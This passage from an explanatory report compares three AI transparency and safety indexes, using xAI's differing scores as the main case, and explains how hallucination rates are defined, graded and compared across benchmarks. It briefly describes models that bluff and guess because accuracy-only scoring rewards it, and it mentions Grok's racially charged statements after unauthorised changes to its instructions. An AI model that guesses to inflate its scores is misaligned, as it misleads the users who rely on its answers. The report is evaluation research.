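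The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. They arranged the evidence in a grading sheet for each domain and gave the sheets to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The experts graded the domains they knew about from A to F, using descriptions of what each grade means, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

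Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 points out of 4.3, and Mistral lowest, with 0.33. The letter grades are less reliable than the numbers, because OpenAI's 2.28 points appear as a C in the summary table and a C+ in the text.

Only two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing grade concern technical documents. One covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a deployed model, and the other covers the behaviour specification. Five concern voluntary cooperation, including whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. The remaining three cover incident reporting, public communication about extreme risks, and the company's stance on regulation. The tests described in system cards mostly count towards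 the risk-assessment grade, so a developer could publish an excellent system card and still get a poor information-sharing grade because it lobbied against a safety bill.

The institute relies on the companies for much of its evidence. It says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Why the scores for xAI differ

| | AI Transparency Atlas | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
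|---|---|---|---|
| Grok version | Not stated for the score | Grok 3 | Grok 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3, depending on the indicator |
| Date of evidence | Late 2025 | Mainly mid-2025 | Up to 3 June 2026 |
| Who gathered it | A search program | The researchers, with an AI agent | The institute's staff, without a survey reply from xAI |
| Who scored it | Three language models | Two researchers per indicator | A panel of experts |
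| What earns credit | Detail on a topic | Disclosure of a specified fact | Good practice, in the experts' judgement |
| Result for xAI | About 80% | 14 out of 100 | F overall, D for information sharing |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. xAI published the card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, too late for an index that scored Grok 3. Mamirov and colleagues used that card in their review of leading developers' documents, but they don't say which Grok models the 80 per cent is based on. xAI may have documented its later model better.

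This can't explain the F, because the institute's staff also used the Grok 4.1 card. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave xAI a D based on evidence up to 8 November 2025, before Grok 4.1 came out. xAI's grade fell in the newer edition even though the card was available. The two grades are not strictly comparable, because the newer edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

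The choice of topics matters more. A developer that wrote in detail about everything in the Atlas except its training data (15 points) and the hardware, software and energy it used (five points) would score 80. If it also disclosed nothing about how many people used the model or who they were, it could score at most 54 on the Stanford index, because it would lose all 34 points for what went into the model and 12 more for usage and impact. xAI's results on the Stanford index partly fit this pattern, with no points for data sources, properties of the data, usage or impact. But xAI also got no points for disclosing risks or the effect of its safeguards, which are central to the Atlas. The difference between the indexes on those topics must come from the later documents, a more lenient standard, or both.

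The Grok 4.1 card shows the difference in standards. According to the Future of Life Institute, it reports tests of the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and compares the results with other models'. The Atlas has five points for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and five for cyber risk, so a card like this could score well on those. But one of the institute's experts found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. It had no data on whether the model could carry out AI research, and xAI had made little effort to draw out the model's full abilities. The institute gave xAI a D- for risk assessment. The Atlas has no points specifically for AI research, and its labels record how fully a topic is documented rather than how hard the developer tried.

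Who gathers the evidence also matters, though probably less. xAI did not write its own report for the Stanford index. In 2024, when companies wrote their own reports, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A gain of that size would have raised xAI's score to about 31, still far below 80.

Anthropic is a useful comparison. Like xAI, it scores about 80 per cent in the Atlas, and the Stanford researchers had to write its report. It was in the middle group on the Stanford index, where scores ran from 26 to 46, so the gap between its two scores is at least 34 points, compared with 66 for xAI. Perhaps half of xAI's gap would therefore appear for any large developer scored in both ways, and the rest reflects xAI's own documents.

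The overall F for xAI covers much besides documents. The institute's experts criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, and gave it an F for governance. Its D for information sharing is more relevant to documents, but even that grade reflects a mix of things. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their deployed models. xAI began doing so after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions in 2025, one of which led it to make racially charged statements. But xAI had published no behaviour specification, didn't answer the survey and was largely silent on policy.

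All three scores can therefore be accurate. In mid-2025 xAI disclosed very little about how it made Grok 3. By the end of the year, a web search found detailed text on most of the Atlas's topics. In June 2026 a panel of experts thought the company's safety practices were poor. An average of the three scores would not measure any of these things.

### Hallucinations and explanations

None of the instruments gives much weight to how often a model states falsehoods. The Atlas gives four of its 100 points for documenting hallucinations, whatever the rate. No indicator in the Stanford index mentions hallucinations in its name or definition. Hallucination tests might help a developer earn the point for evaluating risks, but other tests could earn it too. If Grok began to make twice as many false statements and xAI reported this fully, its scores on the Atlas and the Stanford index would stay the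 same.

In the AI Safety Index, the test results themselves can affect the grade. One of its 37 indicators is TrustLLM, a set of tests whose truthfulness score covers hallucination among other things. Another includes a test of whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. But both indicators belong to the current harms domain, alongside privacy, watermarks and military use, and the experts could weight them as they liked.

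The truthfulness scores differ sharply from the overall ranking. Mistral, which came last overall, had the second-highest truthfulness score, 0.51, just behind Anthropic's 0.52. Google DeepMind, which came third overall, had the lowest truthfulness score of the eight companies with results, 0.40. One set of tests is a weak basis for ranking models by accuracy, but the overall grade barely measures accuracy at all, so it is a poor guide for choosing a model to answer factual questions.

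The instruments cover explanations even less. The Stanford index has one relevant indicator, which gives a company a point if users can see the model's chain of thought, whether or not it is faithful. The Atlas gives no points for explanations, even though Mamirov and colleagues describe interpretability as critical for governance and found that most model cards omit it. The AI Safety Index counts published interpretability research as part of a company's work on technical safety, but has no indicator for the explanations that users see.

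A rater who cares about either subject will have to score it separately, because a document can earn a high total on any of the three indexes while saying almost nothing about it.

### The fields that are usually empty

Audits of many model cards show which gaps are common. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) describes a 2024 study of 32,111 cards by Liang and colleagues. The study found that the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among those developers completed least often. A larger study found an ethics section in only 16.8 per cent of 61,665 cards.

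Mamirov and colleagues read 100 cards on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and some measure of performance. About 65 per cent mentioned safety tests and about 60 per cent mentioned bias, often only in passing. Only about 20 per cent mentioned interpretability. The high figure for performance measures seems to contradict Liang and colleagues' finding on evaluation, most likely because the sample was far smaller and a card can give a score without properly describing the test. The information was also harder to find than it should have been, because the 100 cards had 947 different section titles, including 97 for how to use the model.

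Mamirov and colleagues scored the documents for 50 models and found that hallucinations were among the least covered topics. Each model could earn four points on hallucinations, for a total of 200, and the models lost 124 of these (62 per cent). They lost 148 (74 per cent) on deceptive behaviour.

Large developers omit different information. On the Stanford index, the 13 companies earned on average 15 per cent of the points for properties of the training data, 25 per cent for usage data and 26 per cent for computing, but 69 per cent for acceptable-use policies. A frontier developer that doesn't disclose the size of its training data is therefore like most of its competitors. This omission still leaves the reader uninformed, but it does little to distinguish one developer from another. Failing to publish the results of ability tests, as Midjourney did, is much less common.

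Some information missing from model cards appears in the documents they link to. Xu and colleagues examined 26 models that write computer code for evidence of 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licences, wages and emissions. They scored the model cards alone, then followed the cards' links to technical papers and other documents. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each aspect for each document and had to supply a supporting passage for every "yes". The researchers tested the method against 230 human-labelled cases. The average score rose from 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone to 2.82 with the linked documents. All 26 cards lacked the platform's standard entry for carbon emissions, but technical papers gave some of the figures.

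Scoring only the model cards can reverse the apparent trend in disclosure. Xu and colleagues looked for large changes from one release to the next and found 14 declines and 7 improvements using the cards alone. When they included the linked documents, they found 7 declines and 16 improvements. But following links is also risky, because some of the documents described a different model or version from the one with the card.

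On wages, working conditions, legal employment, culture, and philosophy and religion, the researchers still found no evidence in any document for between 58 and 85 per cent of the models.

### What each instrument is good for

The Stanford index is the best of the three for comparing how open companies are about how their models are made and used. Its indicators are specific enough that two people usually agree on the score, and they work well as a list of questions to ask a developer. Its results are now old, and it is a poor guide to the quality of the disclosed tests.

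The Atlas is useful for a first pass over dozens of models to find out which topics each developer has covered. Its labels can't justify a rating until someone has checked them, by searching further where the label is "absent" and reading the passage where it is "detailed."

The AI Safety Index is most useful for judging how a company handles serious risks, because experts considered the quality of the company's practices as well as how much it publishes. The grading sheets may be more valuable than the grades. They show the evidence on each company side by side, with links to the original documents, so a rater who disagrees with the experts can start from the same material.

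None of the three indexes covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The newest models in the AI Safety Index's evidence are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of digital trading cards that summarise what developers disclose and how they test, includes both newer models. To score them, though, a rater has to apply the criteria afresh. The safest way is to borrow specific indicators from the Stanford index, add separate ones for hallucinations and explanations, follow the links from each model card as Xu and colleagues did, and record the passage that justifies each point. How much each indicator should count depends on what the rating is for.

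## How a hallucination rate is measured

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and testers define its numerator and denominator differently. OpenAI's results for gpt-5-thinking-mini on one set of questions give a rate of 26, 33 or 54 per cent, depending on the denominator. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as an error, which questions the model faced, whether it could search the web, and how accurately the answers were marked. Two developers can therefore report their results honestly and still publish rates that aren't comparable.

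### What counts as an error

A model's answer can contradict facts about the world or the text it was given. Kalai and colleagues found an example of the second kind of error when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the word in the question has only one. Testers mostly measure errors about the world with closed-book tests, in which the model answers from memory, without web search or supplied documents, and the tester compares its answer with a known one. They measure errors about a supplied text with grounded tests, in which they check whether the answer is faithful to the documents.

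The same sentence can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If a document gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, a summary that repeats the mistake passes a grounded test because it is faithful to the document, while a summary that silently corrects the year fails. Grounded tests are therefore more relevant to someone who uses a model to summarise contracts, and closed-book tests to someone who asks it medical questions without supplying documents.

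The tester also has to choose whether to count false answers or false claims, since a long answer such as a biography may contain dozens of claims. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they accept that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers. If each answer makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 2 per cent chance of being false, about 33 per cent of answers will contain a falsehood, and a developer could truthfully report either figure. Counting whole answers suits work that a single false claim can ruin. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a legal test in which a piece of work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

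### Closed-book tests

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, became the standard closed-book test (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each of its 4,326 questions has one short answer that should not change over time. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A person wrote each question and answer and linked to a supporting web page. A second person answered independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. The question writers also saw replies from four OpenAI models and could keep only questions that at least one of the models got wrong.

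SimpleQA's questions are hard by design, because the test excludes those that earlier models found easy. If a model gets 26 per cent of them wrong, its users should not expect the same error rate in everyday answers. SimpleQA is better for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them will mislead a user.

Some of the reference answers are wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and examined the 56 answers that the automatic marking rejected. Fifteen were right. Thirteen were the third person's own mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question asked for the month and year. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, such as asking for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. About 3 per cent of the test is faulty, so even a model that made no factual errors could lose marks on it.

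In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's revision of the SimpleQA test, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the test to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, questions that shared a source page, and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and removed questions with ambiguous or disputed answers. That last step raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5, because some of its apparent mistakes were due to errors in the test. Even after this cleaning, the score depended partly on how difficult the researchers chose to make the test. To keep it difficult, they later dropped questions that several leading models all answered correctly, which lowered Gemini's score by almost three points.

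Google also has a closed-book test in a larger collection called FACTS. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), its questions cover subjects that many users showed interest in, but the researchers again kept only questions that were difficult for models. Wikipedia has to support every answer. Developers normally train on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer more likely means that the model failed to recall a fact than that the fact was missing from its training data.

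*AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, tests professional knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or removed ambiguous ones and filtered them for difficulty. Automation makes the test easy to update, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favour models from the GPT-5 family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

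The results vary by subject. When the test launched, GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model on business questions and Grok 4 on health questions, while Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score. A hospital that chose by overall score would not have picked the model that was most reliable on health questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some and added new ones. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, warns that most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so a drop between versions doesn't mean a model got worse.

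Keeping most questions private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, deliberately or not. SimpleQA is entirely public, so a very good score on it may partly reflect memorised answers. Artificial Analysis has published some of the new questions and found that 86 models scored almost the same on these as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, outsiders can infer that its developer probably trained on them.

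### Grounded tests

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists AA-Omniscience and the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard as benchmarks for factuality. The leaderboard belongs to Vectara, which sells AI search software. Vectara gives each model a set of documents and asks it to summarize each one using only what the document contains. A smaller model trained for the purpose then estimates whether the document supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries classified as unsupported.

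This method needs no list of correct answers, because the document serves as the reference. But it can reward unhelpful caution. A model that copied two sentences from each document would hardly ever hallucinate, but its summaries would be poor. Vectara therefore also publishes how often each model produced a summary and how long the summaries were. A rater should read those figures alongside the hallucination rate.

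The grounded part of FACTS handles the same problem differently. The model receives a long document and a specific request about it. Grader models first reject any reply that doesn't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining replies. Google averages the verdicts of graders from more than one developer, since a grader may favour replies written in the style of its own model family.

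### Checking long answers claim by claim

Most people ask chatbots for advice, plans and explanations, not single facts such as an obscure artist's birth date. The replies mix many facts with opinion and reasoning. To measure errors in such replies, a tester can split each one into separate factual claims and check each claim. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to FActScore, a 2023 method that calculates the share of a text's claims that a reliable source supports.

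Developers can apply the method to prompts that resemble their own traffic. OpenAI has done so with ChatGPT, using a grader model with web access to find and check the claims. This is closer to what users experience than any quiz. But outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompts, and the rate depends on what the grader counts as a claim. Padding also lowers the rate. An answer with two false claims out of ten has a rate of 20 per cent. Adding 30 safe but pointless facts lowers it to 5 per cent, although the reader still sees two falsehoods.

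Robertson and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance which facts to check. Their program picks a random subject, such as the actor Robin Williams, from a database of linked facts. It then prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as his occupation, birthplace and children. The program first checks whether the model declined to answer and whether the reply is broadly about the right subject, then looks for the three facts. A missing fact counts as wrong. A model that declines to answer gets one point out of three, which is more than a model gets for inventing all three details. However, the program may miss false claims elsewhere in the overview, such as an invented award.

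### Tools, instructions and repeated answers

A model with web search can look up the answers to many SimpleQA questions, so the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. A developer that publishes a SimpleQA result therefore has to state whether search was on. But search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model can still bluff when its search finds nothing.

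The wording of the instructions also affects the measured rate. The AA-Omniscience instructions warn the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Few users add such a warning, so the same model may guess more often in ordinary use. The tester also chooses how long the model may reason before it answers. Artificial Analysis lists different reasoning settings of the same model separately, and a rater should use the result for the setting that customers get.

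A language model's output is partly random, so its answer to the same question may differ each time. Jackson and colleagues ran their full test only once per model because when they repeated it ten times on a sample of models, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.005. They presumably calculated this on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale from −100 to 100.

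Wei and colleagues tested how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked models the same questions 100 times and found that the more often a model gave the same answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. They also asked models to state their confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 75 per cent of the time when it states 75 per cent confidence, but all the models tested overstated theirs. A hallucination rate alone does not measure this overconfidence, which matters to users who decide whether to check an answer by how confident the model sounds.

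### Marking the answers

When there are thousands of replies to mark, testers usually have a grader model do it, giving it the question, the reference answer and the reply. SimpleQA has three marks: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer, even though it hedges.

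Other testers are more lenient about hedging. The instructions for the AA-Omniscience grader include an example reply in which the model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the grader is supposed to mark the reply as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rules, the reply would probably count as incorrect because it mentions Goldman.

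Testers also disagree about how to grade incomplete answers. Under SimpleQA's definitions, a reply that omits part of the answer but doesn't contradict it counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's weights, used SimpleQA but told its grader to mark incomplete answers incorrect. A developer that did the same would report a higher hallucination rate from the same replies.

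The grader's instructions may be inconsistent. In their published instructions, Jackson and colleagues tell the grader to accept "100.2 million" when the reference answer is 100 million, but to mark "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million. They also require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but accept 1.75 metres as the height of a person who is 1.73 metres tall.

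Haas and colleagues looked for replies that confuse graders by having the original SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and examining those whose marks varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer was 200, and a model had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The researchers then gave the grader an explicit range for each numerical answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points, although neither the model nor the questions had changed.

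### Three denominators

After grading the answers, the tester has to choose what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models in the announcement of their paper. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong, and abstained on 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, and abstained on one.

| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
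|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | wrong ÷ all questions | 26 ÷ 100 = 26% | 75 ÷ 100 = 75% |
| Wrong share of attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
| Wrong share of misses | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |

The wrong-answer share is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions receives a false answer. The wrong share of attempts is the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one, which is what someone reading an answer needs to know. The wrong share of misses is how often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one, so it measures bluffing. The newer model does better on all three, but a company advertising it would prefer to quote its wrong-answer share of 26 per cent, and a critic could fairly reply that more than half of its answers were wrong.

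Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, and this is the easiest of the three measures to misread. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. The 81 per cent applies only to the 61 per cent of questions it missed, so it gave false answers to about 49 per cent of the whole test. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, got 16 per cent right and had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, so it gave false answers to about 22 per cent of the whole test.

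Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it gave far fewer answers. Leaving partly correct answers aside, both models were wrong in nearly the same share of their attempts, about 58 per cent for Haiku and 56 per cent for GPT-5. A user therefore had about equal reason to doubt either model's answer to one of these questions.

A model can also score worse on this measure after learning more. Suppose a model gets 360 questions right and 160 wrong and abstains on 480, so its wrong share of misses is 25 per cent. Its developer then teaches it 200 of the facts it had abstained on, so it gets 560 right, still gets 160 wrong, and abstains on 280. Its wrong share of misses has risen to 36 per cent, although it knows more and makes no more mistakes.

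Jackson and colleagues include partly correct answers among the misses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the note that launched the test, leaves them out and describes the rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. The difference is small unless a model often gives nearly correct answers, but a rater who recalculates a rate needs to know which formula the tester used.

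### Combining right and wrong answers in one score

A hallucination rate ignores how useful a model is, since a model that never answers has a wrong-answer share of zero. AA-Omniscience therefore has a net score as its main measure:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero but are included in the total number of questions. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means there were as many wrong answers as right ones.

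Very different models can get the same net score. On 1,000 questions, a model with 570 right answers, 370 wrong and 60 abstentions scores 20, and so does a model with 360 right, 160 wrong and 480 abstentions. Wrong answers make up 86 per cent of the first model's misses and 25 per cent of the second's. The first model would suit someone who wants as many leads as possible and checks every answer, while the second is better for someone who will act on the answers without checking. A rater should therefore record the three counts as well as the net score.

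Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that refused every question would have scored zero under their formula and come fourth against the 36 models they tested, because only three models scored above zero. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

Wei and colleagues combine the results differently for SimpleQA, using the F-score. This is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that are correct. On this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets about 30 and o4-mini about 24. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score leaves a loophole for guessing. One more guess improves the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30 therefore gains by making any guess with a better than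 15 per cent chance of being right, even though most such guesses will be false. SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues, keeps the F-score and so has the same loophole.

### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

The loophole is much larger in tests that count only right answers. In the figures above, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24 per cent against 22, so it would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard despite giving nearly three times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though possibly less than for an answer that was fair but contained a hallucination.

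Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. The tester picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average result of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model that maximises its score will answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is one point, as in AA-Omniscience. At 0.75 it is three points (the paper has two, a misprint), and at 0.9 it is nine. Accuracy-only scoring sets t to zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

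The older OpenAI model gives two more right answers per 100 questions than the newer one but 49 more wrong ones, so a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse their order.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a tester can vary it and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. The second is to put penalties into the main capability tests, which developers care about most, rather than add more specialised hallucination tests. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software.

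One objection to this second proposal is that wrong attempts are sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis agrees with Kalai and colleagues about factual questions, but writes in its launch note that attempts which may fail are worth making in other work, such as writing new features for a program. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. The objection is convincing where checking is easy, and much less so where a plausible but faulty repair could go unnoticed for months.

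Another difficulty is choosing the threshold. Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty for wrong answers, but described the choice of its size as somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies by use. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the model is told what it is, and that one model could then be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bolder one under others.

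Changing the scores is less certain to change the models. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under accuracy-only scoring, but they didn't train models under both scoring systems. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were released when developers faced the same public benchmarks, yet Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed on 26 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly and GPT-5 on 81 per cent. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain before the benchmarks change. Even if the benchmarks did change, human raters would still prefer confident answers.

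Hallucination can be avoided, though others reply that it can't. The lower bound on errors, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved in a simpler form in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covers only models without post-training. Kalai and colleagues describe a counterexample to the general claim: a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates but is of little use to most people, so the practical question is how many good answers a developer has to give up for each false one it prevents. The three counts for a model show part of this trade-off, which a single hallucination rate hides.

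### When the grader makes mistakes

Graders make mistakes, and these distort the measured rate most when the model makes few. If a model makes 1,000 claims and ten are false, the true rate is 1 per cent. A grader that is right 95 per cent of the time, on true and false claims alike, will on average reject 9.5 of the ten false claims and 49.5 of the 990 true ones. The measured rate is then 5.9 per cent, almost six times the true rate, and only about one in six of the rejected claims is false.

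The same grader makes it hard to tell good models apart. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent would have a measured rate of 6.8 per cent, so it would look only slightly worse than the first model despite making twice as many errors. The distortion is small when the true rate is high. If 75 per cent of the claims were false, the measured rate would be 72.5 per cent.

A tester who knows how accurate the grader is can correct for this:

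true rate = (measured rate + T − 1) ÷ (F + T − 1)

Here T is the share of true claims that the grader accepts, and F is the share of false claims that it rejects. In the example, (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) gives 0.01, the true rate of 1 per cent.

When the hallucination rate is low, the correction only works if T is known very precisely. If the grader really accepted 94 per cent of true claims rather than 95, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero. A tester who checked the grader on 300 true claims would know T only to within about 2.5 percentage points. That margin is small enough to correct a rate of 30 per cent but too large to correct a rate of 1 per cent.

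The evidence on real graders is mixed. Wei and colleagues informally checked 300 marked SimpleQA replies, 100 for each mark, and disagreed with the grader on two. But when the same kind of grader marked the third person's answers to the 1,000 questions, 15 of its 56 rejections were mistakes, which raised the measured error rate from 4.1 to 5.6 per cent. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human markers better than three alternatives did, but they don't report how often it agreed. Artificial Analysis now uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for version 1.1, which is another reason not to compare version 1.1 scores with the old ones.

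Longer answers are harder to grade. In the test by Robertson and colleagues, the check on whether a reply was about the right subject agreed with human judgement 79 per cent of the time, and the automatic check on individual facts that followed agreed about 88 per cent of the time. If the fact check were equally likely to misjudge true and false claims, a model that got every fact right would appear to get about 12 per cent wrong. A developer that reports a claim-level rate of 1 or 2 per cent therefore needs to show that its grader hardly ever rejects a true claim.

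### How precise the rate is

Even with perfect marking, a test covers only a sample of the questions that people might ask. If a model gets 26 per cent of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions wrong, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. On the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified it would be about 2.7 points, so a two-point difference between models there could easily be due to chance. The margin is also wider when the error rate counts only the questions a model answered. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 per cent of the full test, so the margin for its error rate on those questions is about 2.1 points.

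These calculations assume that the questions are independent. The 119 questions about Colombian municipalities are not, since a model trained on one good list of founding dates may get most of them right. Near-duplicates make a test look more precise than it is, so removing them, as Haas and colleagues did, reduces precision less than the smaller number of questions suggests.

When a hallucination rate is very low, a test that finds no errors can be misleading. If a tester finds no false answers among 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would answer 300 questions without an error about one time in 20. At that rate, a service that answers a million daily questions would produce 10,000 false answers a day.

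## Reading the hallucination rates that developers publish

The hallucination figures in a developer's documents usually show whether a model did better than its predecessor on a test that the developer chose. They are much weaker evidence of how often customers will get false answers, and they rarely allow a comparison between companies. The first two rows of the table below describe the September 2026 model cards, and the other four describe older releases.

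| Developer and model | Test | What the figure counts | Web search | Size and error bars | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | ChatGPT conversations in which users reported factual errors | Responses with any error, and responses that repeat the reported error | Not stated | No figures in the text | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Public questions from AA-Omniscience | Right answers minus wrong ones, divided by all questions | Off | Number of questions not stated, but error bars used | Earlier Claude models |
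| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | SimpleQA Verified | Right answers divided by all questions | Off | 1,000 questions, no error bars | Gemini 2.5 Pro and rival models |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Questions from its own users, and 500 biographies | Factual errors | On | No error bars | Grok 4 Fast |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | None | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | SimpleQA | Right answers divided by all questions | Off | 4,326 questions, no error bars | Rival models |

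Google and DeepSeek published accuracy rates rather than hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1 per cent of the questions right and DeepSeek-V3 got 24.9 per cent, but neither developer divided the rest into wrong answers and abstentions. Wrong answers could make up as much as 27.9 per cent of Gemini's total and 75.1 per cent of DeepSeek's. xAI reported an error rate of 4.22 per cent for Grok 4.1 on questions from its own users, down from 12.09 per cent for Grok 4 Fast. Both models could search the web, so these rates show little about how often Grok makes errors without search. Meta's card for Llama 4 had benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, code and images, but no hallucination rate. Google and xAI have released newer models, so a rater should look for current figures before lowering these companies' ratings.

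### OpenAI's changing tests

OpenAI has changed its hallucination test several times in a year, so its cards don't provide a consistent series of rates. The GPT-5.2 card, from December 2025, had hallucination figures for both claims and responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, has no hallucination test among its safety evaluations.

In May, OpenAI reported results from a fuller version of the test in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It used three sets of prompts: prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, prompts from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader model with web access checked the responses for mistakes. OpenAI reported the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one, and found significant improvements over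 GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported results only for the user-flagged conversations and omitted the claim-level figure. The Astra card has the same reduced test. Instant is a separate line of faster models, so OpenAI may report different things for it. But a hospital or law firm considering Astra no longer gets results for the set of questions closest to its own work.

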